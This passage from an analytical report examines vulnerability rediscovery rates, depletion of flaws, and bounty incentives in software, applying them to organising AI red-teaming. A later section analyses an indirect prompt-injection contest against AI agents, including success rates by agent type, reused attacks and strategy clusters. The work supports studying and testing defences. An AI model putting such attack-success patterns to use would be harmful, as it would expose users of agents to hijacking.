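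This showed that rediscovery was not negligible, but the percentage excludes another 106 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited nobody, presumably because its own staff had found them or someone had already made them public. Including them would lower the rate to 4.9%. However, the true rate could be higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw it already knew about.

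In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) compiled a much larger collection of vulnerabilities from four open-source projects. They included only those of high or critical severity, except in the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered only if two different parties reported it. Google's automated testing system could be one of them if the other was outside Google.

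| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. In the original version, published that July, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but some of those labels marked repeat reports from Google's own automated system or from a single person. After the researchers rechecked the records, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

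OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate is the least reliable. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company discovered Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the rate excludes the best-known rediscovery in the software's history. Including it would raise the rate to about 5%.

### A lower figure from private exploits

A 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found much less rediscovery. According to Herr and colleagues, RAND checked how often other people found and publicised 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group had collected over 14 years. The rate was 5.8% over a year and below 1% over 90 days. In Herr and colleagues' own data, the rates after three months were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

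Herr and colleagues criticise RAND's data as small and impossible to check. RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of the vulnerabilities, which leaves about 127, or nine a year, and published little more than summary statistics. They also point out that RAND measured how often the public finds flaws that one specialised group already knows about, while they measured how often any two parties report the same flaw to a vendor.

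Other things being equal, RAND's rate should have been higher than the other study's, not lower. Vendors didn't know about RAND's vulnerabilities and so couldn't fix them, which meant outsiders could keep looking, while in the other study a fix often cut the search short. The most likely explanation is that the private group's vulnerabilities were much harder to find than those people usually report. RAND believed that its collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. If so, its low rate may be the better guide for an organiser worried about the most capable attackers, despite the small sample.

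### Fourteen years of browser reports

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied many more valid security reports: 25,358 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They removed repeat reports by the same person and cases where Firefox's developers had opened a fuller report of a flaw that was already reported.

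They then compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly go to testers.

| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to fix | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 80.7 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12.4 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 73.6 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103.4 | 12.4% |

The flaws remaining in Chromium's stable releases were probably harder to find, even though people rediscovered them twice as often. About 6.5 times as many outsiders reported flaws in these releases, and each flaw stayed open about 6.5 times as long, so we would expect rediscovery to have more than doubled if the flaws had been equally hard to find. Atefi and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

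For Firefox, the greater number of people and the shorter time to fix roughly cancel out. Multiplying reporters by days gives about 30,000 for each kind of release, yet people rediscovered flaws in development releases a third more often. The measure is crude because most reporters were probably active for only part of the decade, but it supports the same conclusion.

The HackerOne model from 2015 suggested a far larger difference. Herr and colleagues report that its simulation gave a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for mature software. Both browsers' stable releases have rates well above 1%, perhaps because developers keep adding new code to them.

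Atefi and colleagues also found that rediscoveries cluster in the first few days after the original report, then continue at a low rate for a long time. They infer that each browser has a limited pool of easily found flaws, while others may stay hidden for years. This difference in how easily flaws are found makes the two-team estimate too low.

Browser makers' own teams and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaw. In Chromium, for example, internal reports most often described an error in the limits of a memory buffer, while outside reports most often described the use of an expired pointer. An organiser with a capable internal team may therefore gain more from outsiders than from enlarging that team. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on comparing staff with outsiders would also probably be too high.

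Two red-teamers who often find the same flaws might both be looking in places that attackers ignore. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. However, the numbers are small, and attackers naturally prefer severe flaws in software that people use.

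### Why the rates differ

Published rediscovery rates vary widely, even for a single browser. Herr and colleagues cite a 2013 study that put the rate for Chrome at 4.6%, less than half their own figure. Atefi and colleagues' figure for Chrome's stable releases falls between the two.

Much of the variation may come from how long each flaw stays open. Once a vendor has published a fix, there is little reason to report the flaw again, so most records capture only the period between the first report and the fix. Suppose that outsiders come across a certain flaw once a year on average, at random times. The chance that someone reports it again before the fix depends heavily on how quickly the fix arrives:

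| Time to fix | Chance of a second report |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% |
| 30 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 22% |
| 1 year | 63% |

The flaw and the testers are the same in every row, yet the first three rows cover almost the whole range of rates in the studies above. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects might fix a flaw in as little as seven days, which could be another reason for OpenSSL's low rate.

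Missing records also lower the rates. People at Cisco and Apple told Herr and colleagues that internal fixes might go unrecorded, and when an outsider later reports the same flaw, many organisations probably don't log it as a duplicate. Other things raise the rates. Some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra bounties, and staff may merge reports of different flaws. A public report can also draw other researchers to the same part of a program, so their later finds aren't independent. Herr and colleagues think their figures are, on balance, underestimates.

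The effect of severity is less clear. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that rediscovery was least common for its most severe category, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two. However, Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical flaws more often than average in both browsers. They suggest that larger rewards for severe flaws attract more people to them, which may explain the higher rate.

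For an organiser deciding whether to recruit, the share of reports that are duplicates is more useful than the share of flaws with a second finder. One vulnerability in Herr and colleagues' data counts only once in the rediscovery rate, even though it drew 11 duplicate reports that somebody had to read. In Atefi and colleagues' data, about 15% of the valid reports for Chromium and 21% of those for Firefox were duplicates, so around four in five were new to the developers.

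Browser developers kept removing the flaws that people had already found, which makes the low overlap among browser researchers weaker evidence for recruitment. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser normally leaves the model unchanged for weeks so that everyone faces the same target. In the worked example, with twenty testers and a fixed target, about 56 of the 87 valid reports (64%) were duplicates. We should therefore expect more overlap among red-teamers attacking a fixed model than among browser researchers, even if the two groups are equally varied.

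### When testers share an AI tool

In 2005, Ozment listed similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery, and language models have since given large numbers of people very similar tools. The change is easiest to see in Linux. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, who said in April that duplicate reports, sometimes from people using slightly different tools, were now arriving daily, which had never happened before. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that in May Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" on the project's security mailing list and blamed people using the same tools to find the same things.

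Other developers had noticed the same pattern. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, described several independent groups using language models and reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo, when developers keep a flaw secret as they prepare a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), another Linux developer, replied that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix.

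The kernel's developers have changed their rules in response. Their guide to reporting security bugs, revised in November 2026, states that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that fixes for these bugs now go through the public process, while the code that triggers them stays private. The developers reason that secrecy protects nobody if several people already know about the bug.

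This idea predates the November revision. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes much of the same sentence from the documentation for Linux 7.1, an earlier release. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that the largest of the November changes only reordered existing paragraphs. The developers also haven't said what rate they mean by "often".

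More reports would lead to more duplicates even if every reporter used a different tool. Tarreau said the security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Suppose people report flaws at random from a pool of 350, and each flaw stays open for a week. Chance alone would then produce about one duplicate a year at 2.5 reports a week, and about one a day at seven reports a day.

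The extra reports could explain nearly everything Tarreau described if Linux had only 350 security flaws, but it almost certainly has far more. With 3,500, chance would produce a duplicate only about every ten days. So people using AI tools are probably finding flaws from a much smaller set than the kernel contains, though some of those flaws may be easier for anyone to find.

Shared tools make the two-team estimate harder to interpret. Suppose the teams with 30 and 20 finds both start using a tool that gives them the same 10 new flaws. Their totals rise to 40 and 30, with 16 shared, so the estimate falls from 100 to 75. The teams have now found 54 flaws, and only 21 more seem to remain, when the true figure is 46. The tool has helped them find more flaws, but it has also made the testing look more complete than it is.

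People with the same tool won't always get the same results, because a language model's output varies between runs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome security team runs its vulnerability-finding models over the same code several times for this reason. The team also combines models to benefit from their different strengths. Neither practice would help much if every run and every model found the same flaws.

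Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, is more doubtful about the variety models provide. She told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that adding models doesn't necessarily bring the range of perspectives that people do, especially if the models learned from similar data and examine the same targets. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view, but the view is compatible with Google's experience, since several models could differ and still differ less than several people do.

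Testers may respond by moving away from crowded areas. According to Sprague, 68% of respondents to a HackerOne survey said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Google has encouraged a similar shift. By March 2026, Chrome's bounty programme had received more reports than in all of 2025, and Google changed it to favour reports that add to what its own teams are finding. Neither Google nor Sprague gives a duplicate rate, so it isn't clear how much overlap rose in these programmes or whether the changes have reduced it.

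### What counts as one flaw in an AI model

All these rates depend on someone deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw. Software developers can reasonably test this by checking whether one fix deals with both. Several vulnerabilities in Stagefright, Android's media library, looked closely related, but the fix for the original one left many of the others exploitable, so Herr and colleagues treated them as separate flaws.

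Even in software, people sometimes misjudge whether reports describe the same flaw. Chrome's database listed two reports as duplicates of a flaw in how the browser handled a text form, but one was about a different program and nobody could reproduce the other.

The developer of an AI model could apply a similar test by training the model to resist one attack and then trying another. But the result would depend on the fix. A narrow filter might stop only the first attack, so the two would count as separate flaws, while a broad round of training might stop both, so they would count as one.

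An organiser can instead group attacks by their exact wording, by strategy (the attacker's general approach), or by the underlying weakness they seem to exploit. The choice can completely change how much the teams' findings appear to overlap. In this invented example, one team submits 30 successful attacks and another submits 20.

| What counts as one flaw | Team A | Team B | Shared | Shared, as a share of all different flaws | Estimated total |
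|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0% | No finite estimate |
| Nearly identical wording | 25 | 18 | 3 | 7.5% | 150 |
| Strategy | 12 | 10 | 8 | 57% | 15 |
| Underlying weakness | 4 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 4 |

Looking at the same 50 attacks, someone who favours recruiting could count exact prompts and argue that the teams have barely begun, while someone who favours a better protocol could count underlying weaknesses and argue that a third team would add almost nothing. An organiser who decides what to count after seeing the results can therefore support either position.

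The best unit depends on what the organiser will do with the findings. A team building a filter for particular phrasings needs to know about different wordings. A team that plans to retrain the model probably cares more about strategies and weaknesses, although weaknesses are the hardest to identify.

Overlap among red-teamers in the Gray Swan contests seems to vary about as much as in the invented example. Only one of Dziemian and colleagues' five groups of nearly identical attacks came from more than one person, a rediscovery rate of 20% for those groups, though not for the whole contest. But the 27 strategy categories averaged 320 successes each, so very few strategies were probably unique to one person.

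Overlap is even higher when measured by outcomes. In the 2025 challenge, the top five participants probably all broke the same 924 combinations of model and scenario, which is complete overlap, though they may have used quite different attacks.

Randomness in the model's replies can also hide overlap. Suppose two testers think of the same attack, which works in one run out of five, and each tries it once. If it works for one of them, there is still an 80% chance that it fails for the other, who then has nothing to report. The organiser would see only one tester reporting the flaw and might conclude that few people think of that attack. Recording failed attempts as well as successes, and rerunning them before comparing the testers' lists, would reveal some of this overlap.

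## Whether findings run out as testing continues

Testing programmes usually find new flaws more slowly as they go on. This may be because the system has few flaws left, the testers have moved on to something else, or the method has already found nearly everything it can. Spending on recruitment helps if testers have moved on, but does little if few flaws are left. If the method has reached its limit, recruits help only if they use a different method.

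Counting attempts as well as finds helps to tell these causes apart:

| Cause of the decline | New flaws per week | New flaws per 1,000 attempts | What would raise the rate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few flaws left | Falls | Falls | Only changes that add flaws |
| Testers leaving | Falls | Roughly steady | More testers |
| Method at its limit | Falls | Falls | A different method |

Most records don't include the number of attempts. Bug bounties record what each person earned but not how long they searched, so the decline of about 1/t^0.4 that Maillart and colleagues measured could have any of these causes. Even when an organiser counts attempts, nobody can tell whether the system has few flaws left or the method has reached its limit until somebody tries another method.

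### Whether software runs out of vulnerabilities

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether the vulnerabilities in widely used software were running out as people found them. If so, people should have found fewer in a given release each quarter as it aged. The data came from a US government index of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003.

| Program | Released | Vulnerabilities | Trend in finds per quarter |
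|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 |

None of the four trends was statistically significant, so Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. But the test could easily have missed a real decline. Red Hat Linux 7.0 averaged fewer than five vulnerabilities a quarter, and its fitted line dropped by about six over the period. Even a fall that steep could have been chance, because the counts were so small and uneven.

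Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000. The rate of discovery clearly declined only for the 1999 group. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities also showed a decline, but exaggerated it, because a program released in 2001 could not have contained a four-year-old vulnerability by 2003. For this best case, Rescorla gives the half-life, the time it takes people to find half of the vulnerabilities, as 2.5 years in one part of the paper and about 3.5 in another. The fitted curve gives 2.8 years.

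If the flaws in an AI model ran out at that pace, a developer that replaced the model after six months would have found only about 12% of them. The real figure could be much higher, because contests pack far more searching into a few weeks than most software receives, but flaws have little time to run out when a model is replaced so soon.

The biggest weakness in Rescorla's data is the lack of a separate measure of search effort. The totals could have held steady because more people were searching, even if each search found less. New kinds of vulnerability could also have kept the totals up, since each brings a fresh supply to find. Rescorla thought the mix of kinds had stayed fairly constant from 2001 to 2003 but had too little data to analyse them separately. Rescorla advised putting somewhat less effort into routine vulnerability hunting, but thought research on new kinds of vulnerability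 or on automated discovery might well be worthwhile.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found clearer signs of depletion in the operating system OpenBSD, which it followed through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Ozment and Schechter worked out when each vulnerability had entered the code, so they could separate old code from new. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already there at the start of the period, and people reported these at a declining rate. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these old vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. Some of the decline may reflect fading interest in old code.

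Automated testing largely avoids the problem of measuring effort, because machines run steadily and researchers can count every input. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers still had steeply diminishing returns, so discovery can slow sharply even when effort doesn't drop. Human testers may slow down less, because they can change methods when they stop finding flaws, while a fuzzer keeps repeating the same one.

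### The chance that the next find is new

An organiser in the middle of an exercise can estimate how productive more of the same testing would be. The Good–Turing estimate requires only the number of valid reports so far, n, and the number of flaws that appear in exactly one of them, f₁. The chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is roughly:

f₁ / n

This is because any of the n reports could have arrived last. The last report would have revealed a new flaw only if no other report described the same one, and that is true of f₁ of the reports. If q is the chance that a report concerns a particular flaw, the average value of f₁/n is the sum of q(1 − q)^(n−1) over all the flaws, which is exactly the chance that a report reveals a flaw missing from n − 1 others. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Böhme's *STADS* applies it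 to fuzzing.

Suppose testers have submitted 200 valid reports, and judges sort them into 60 flaws, 24 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is 24/200, or 12%, so another 50 reports would reveal about six new flaws at most. If only 6 of the 60 flaws appeared once, the chance would be 3%, and another 50 reports would reveal one or two. The organiser has much more reason to continue in the first case, even though both cases have the same number of reports and flaws.

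The 12% estimate is fairly rough at this size. If another 12 flaws appear exactly twice, random variation alone gives it a 95% range of about 5% to 19%.

A low chance of finding a new flaw also doesn't mean that few remain. The table shows the estimate for the earlier example of a model with 100 flaws, half of them rare.

| Testers | Valid reports | Flaws found | Flaws reported once | Chance the next report is new | Flaws left |
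|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 27% | 78 |
| 40 | 174 | 43.8 | 20.0 | 11% | 56 |
| 100 | 435 | 61.1 | 17.0 | 4% | 39 |

After a hundred testers, only about one report in 26 reveals a new flaw, but 39 flaws remain unfound, 37 of them rare. Given that low rate, an organiser might reasonably stop testing. The one-in-26 estimate is still correct, because it is for what the next similar tester will report, not for how many flaws are left.

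An attacker may not resemble the testers. If the recruit in the earlier example, who finds only rare flaws, arrived after the hundred testers, about 74% of their finds would be new, compared with the 4% that the estimate predicts. An attacker who knows that the developer has fixed the obvious flaws has good reason to look for rare ones.

Red-teamers also adapt to what works. In the example with 200 reports, suppose one participant discovers a reliable attack and submits another 100 versions of it. The estimate falls from 12% to 8%, even though nobody has searched anywhere new and the remaining flaws are as easy to find as before. Counting each person at most once per flaw would prevent this.

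Reward rules can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the organiser pays only for the first report of each flaw, and testers therefore don't report repeats, each of the 60 flaws will appear only once and the formula will give 100%. To use the formula, the organiser has to collect repeat reports and probably pay something for them.

### Successes that kept coming

Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes from 271,588 attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a Gray Swan contest held in late 2025. The contest seems at first to show that red-teamers don't run out of findings. The organisers used four of the 41 scenarios in a pilot round, so the results for each model cover at most 37 scenarios. Participants succeeded most often against agents using business and household tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

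For every model, the number of successful attacks rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts. A thousand attempts late in the contest produced about as many successes as a thousand early on. If participants had been running out of attacks that worked, later attempts would have succeeded less often. One model's successes did level off for a while, but Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a temporary fault in access to the model.

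However, a single flaw could produce a straight line. The developers did not have to repair anything during the contest, so an attack that worked in the first week would normally still work in the last. Someone whose only attack succeeded once in 30 tries could keep adding about 33 successes per thousand tries until the contest ended.

The rule for removing duplicates would have left most of these in. The researchers deleted an attack only if its text exactly matched another attack on the same model in the same scenario. A participant could change one character, or paste the same text into a different scenario, and it would count as a separate success.

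Participants reused attacks, so successes can rise faster because one discovery is applied many times. One person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. For several models, successes began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reapplying them. On two models, the sharpest rises coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked widely.

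Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 1,670 times, at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. All but 37 of those successes repeated an outcome that participants had already achieved. Some of the repeats may have exploited different weaknesses, so the number of flaws isn't necessarily 37.

### How many flaws lie behind the successes

There is only weak evidence that a handful of attacks produced nearly all the successes. The researchers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks, which contain only 117 successes. That is about 4% of the 2,679 successes that they selected for further testing, which seem to be the ones they searched for such groups.

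However, the search would have missed many near-copies. The researchers kept at most nine successes for each combination of model and scenario, and they reported a group only if it covered at least three scenarios. If someone reworded the same attack a hundred times in one scenario, at most nine versions per model would have entered the sample, and none would have appeared in the reported groups. The true share of near-copies could therefore be much higher than 4%.

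The strategy analysis doesn't show whether findings run out either. A language model labelled each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the researchers reduced to 27 strategies using another model and their own judgement. They then assigned an average of four of these strategies to each attempt.

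The strategies had similar success rates. For 24 of the 27, between 3.0% and 4.3% of attempts succeeded, whereas the rates for different models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Each strategy is probably too broad to count as one flaw, since attempts with the same label can look quite different and succeed for different reasons.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success reveals a new flaw is implausible for these data because the researchers' choices determine it in advance. If each combination of text, model and scenario counts as a separate flaw, the estimate is 100%, because the researchers deleted repeats and every remaining success is unique. If each of the 27 strategies counts as one flaw, the estimate is zero, because even the rarest strategy had about 18 successes and none appeared only once. The real chance must lie between these, but neither the number of successes nor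 the list of strategies shows where.

A better test would plot how the number of distinct groups of attacks grows with the number of attempts, using all 8,648 successes and a definition of "distinct" chosen in advance. If that curve flattened while total successes kept rising, participants were mostly reusing old ideas. The UK and US government institutes that advised on the contest have the full data and could run this test.

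Participation was too uneven to treat the contest as 464 similar searches. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes, making roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. If the same 50 people led both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others but tried far more. Whether the total number of successes kept rising therefore depended mainly on a few dozen people staying interested.

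There was no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. This doesn't show whether flaws were running out, because a hundred people reusing the same attack could succeed as often as a hundred people using different attacks.

Further successes against weak models also reveal little about strong ones. When the researchers reran the selected attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B but only 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Almost none of the attacks that originally succeeded against the Qwen model worked on Opus. Participants could have kept adding successes against the weaker models without finding anything that worked on the strongest one.

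### A new method on an old target

Linux shows how much a method can miss. Raymond used it in 1997 as his main example of what many reviewers could achieve, and programmers have now been reading and repairing its code for 35 years. For much of the 6.x series, developers fixed around 500 recorded vulnerabilities per release. That number rose sharply in 2026, as more people began searching the code with AI.

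Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel (the core of the operating system), published a chart of these counts in August. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, using the same chart, gives roughly 1,200 and nearly 2,000. On either reading, the count at least tripled. In July, the kernel team published 432 vulnerabilities in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026).

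Microsoft also fixed more flaws. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes a report that the company fixed 206 in June, 622 in July and 974 in September. The report links the increase to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding bugs and came out in April. But Mythos can't have started the rise in Linux, because Willy Tarreau, in the comment that Willison quoted on 3 April, dated the jump in security reports to the beginning of the year.

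These counts exaggerate the number of serious discoveries. The kernel team can assign a vulnerability number to any fix for a bug that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, which covers many ordinary bugs. The team presumably used the same definition when the count was near 500, so the definition alone can't explain the increase, but AI tools may have raised the share of minor bugs. Tom's Hardware reports that many of the findings were low-priority, often in obscure driver code, and that some were wrong. The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of 648 recent changes, which were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

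It is also unclear how many of the vulnerabilities were old, because developers constantly add code to Linux and some of it contains new flaws. Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, in which case "we could in fact be purging a long backlog" (quoted in rgmoore, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*). Fixes in one August test version included a memory flaw that had been in the kernel for eight years, according to Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*, which doesn't state how the flaw was found. Dating every vulnerability, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would show how much of the increase came from old code.

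Even so, a jump this large is hard to explain by new code alone. New tools raised the count within a few releases. Before that, the steady count of about 500 per release could have been mistaken for a natural rate that a few hundred more readers would barely change. The increase supports spending on better methods, but the tools also made searching easy enough for many more people to try it. Because method and headcount changed together, we can't tell from the Linux figures how much each contributed.

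In November, Linus Torvalds suggested that the flood of Linux kernel bug reports might be easing. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on a part of the kernel called BPF, had claimed that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. In a message quoted by Slashdot, Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" but believed that most other areas had not reached that point.

Starovoitov claims that the queue of bug reports is shrinking, but that doesn't mean flaws are running out. If developers receive 50 reports a week and fix 60, the queue shrinks even if discovery hasn't slowed. Developers could have started fixing bugs faster by using AI themselves.

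A project can run short of reviewers before it runs out of flaws. In the same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, announced plans to stop reviewing most code outside the areas Stoakes maintains, because AI-generated changes had become too numerous. If enough reviewers do the same, the number of recorded vulnerabilities could fall because nobody has time to confirm new reports. To find out whether BPF is running low on flaws, its developers could run the same AI tool on the same code at regular intervals and count the new confirmed flaws. If the count fell towards zero, they could try a stronger model before concluding that few flaws were left.

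## What rewards and entry rules change

Raising the reward changes the protocol, but it can also attract more testers. Extra findings after the increase could therefore come from having more testers or from each tester finding more on average. Researchers who know when each person joined can separate the two effects by comparing what existing testers found before and after the change, then looking at what newcomers added.

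### What Google got for higher rewards

Wang, Banchio and colleagues did this with Google's internal records in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). All six authors were affiliated with Google Research. In July 2024, Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time since 2013. The top reward for a flaw in Tier 0, the products where an attack could have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

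The researchers counted the distinct security flaws that outsiders reported in 2023 and 2024, which covers the 18 months before the increase and the six months after it. In total, 487 people reported 957 flaws to the main programme and a cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024. For comparison, the researchers used two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software, whose rewards did not change. A total of 199 people reported 367 flaws to those two programmes.

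In the programmes with higher rewards, the monthly number of flaws rose by about 13, or 35%. In the comparison programmes it rose by 11%, which could easily have been chance. Google's average payment per flaw rose by roughly 170%, so the elasticity (the percentage change in valid findings for each 1% change in the reward) was only about 0.2. It was far higher for the most valuable flaws.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% range |
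|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6 | 49.6 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity matters for a budget because an organiser who raises the reward also pays more for findings that would have arrived anyway. If R is the average reward and η is the elasticity, each additional finding from a small increase costs about R(1 + 1/η). That is nearly six times the average reward when the elasticity is 0.21, and about 14% more than the average reward when it is 7.24.

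Google's payments for Tier 0 flaws show that raising rewards can be a good deal. The company received six of these flaws in the 18 months before the increase, at an average of $7,417 each, and 20 in the following six months, at an average of $16,626 each. It spent about $53,000 more a month and received three more flaws a month, so each extra flaw cost about $17,600, which seems cheap for one with global impact.

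However, the range for Tier 0 is so wide because it is based on only 26 flaws. The elasticity also depends on how we measure reward. The researchers used the average amount Google paid, which changes with the quality of the reports as well as with the posted rates. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although Google had not changed the posted rewards. If we use the posted maximum for Tier 0, which rose by 222%, the elasticity drops from about 7 to about 4.

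The separate cloud programme is a bigger problem for the overall result, because it launched three months after the reward increase and may have attracted attention of its own. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud-related flaws, leaving 500 from 266 people, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of Tier 0 flaws and exceptionally good reports still did. Google offered its top researchers a large grant that December, which may have drawn them away from ordinary bounties, so the result without cloud flaws doesn't prove that the cloud launch explained the original rise. The evidence that higher rewards produced better findings is still much stronger than the evidence that they produced more.

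### Who found the extra flaws

Wang and colleagues defined veterans as people who had submitted a report before the reward increase. Veterans found fewer flaws in total afterwards, which is normal because some people always leave or run out of ideas. Their share of all flaws found was also smaller than in the previous six months or the second half of 2023. But they found more Tier 0 flaws and submitted more exceptionally good reports than before. The higher reward seems to have led some of them to look for harder and more valuable flaws.

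Newcomers accounted for much of the overall increase, even though the number of people submitting their first report each month did not rise significantly. Their contribution to the increase came from a small group who each found several flaws in their first six months. Most newcomers never found a valid flaw, before or after the increase.

The reward therefore changed who joined much more than how many joined. Wang and colleagues suggest that these newcomers may have been more skilled, may have worked harder because of the pay, or may have moved from other companies' programmes, but they can't tell from their data which of these happened. If the researchers moved from elsewhere, Google gained partly at other companies' expense, and if every company raised its bounties, each would benefit less than Google did.

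Wang and colleagues also distinguish professionals, who earn much of their income by looking for flaws, from people who come across a flaw while using a product for something else. The second group will report what they find as long as the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up, but paying them more doesn't make them come across more flaws. This would explain why higher rewards had little effect on the total number of reports but a strong effect on reports of the hardest flaws, which probably require deliberate searching.

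### A weak response on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that the supply of valid reports to bounty programmes on HackerOne had an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 with respect to bounty size. They used the platform's data on more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounty would have brought in about half a report more.

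This is close to Google's figure of 0.21 for all flaws, so the two studies disagree less than the 7.24 for Tier 0 suggests. Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally, so their figure doesn't measure whether higher bounties bring better reports. They also compared bounties across programmes and months, whereas Wang and colleagues studied one large increase.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they could not control for severity. Severe flaws are usually harder to find and earn larger bounties. A month with one severe flaw would have a high average payment but a low count, which makes higher pay look less effective than it is. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that beginners care little about pay because they want experience and exposure, while the best researchers care more. Google's results fit that description well.

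Higher pay is a poor way to keep up the number of reports as a programme ages. In one of Sridhar and Ng's models, a programme receives about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month after another 20 months. To make up that loss through pay alone, an organiser would have to multiply the bounty by more than 40, according to the same model. That figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the data, but it suggests that an ageing programme needs something else. Sridhar and Ng suggest adding new code for researchers to examine.

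Sridhar and Ng also found no significant loss of reports when other companies launched programmes, whereas Maillart and colleagues had found that new launches drew reports away. Sridhar and Ng object that companies may have joined HackerOne because existing programmes were receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with high report counts, which would hide a loss, so it can't explain why Maillart and colleagues found one.

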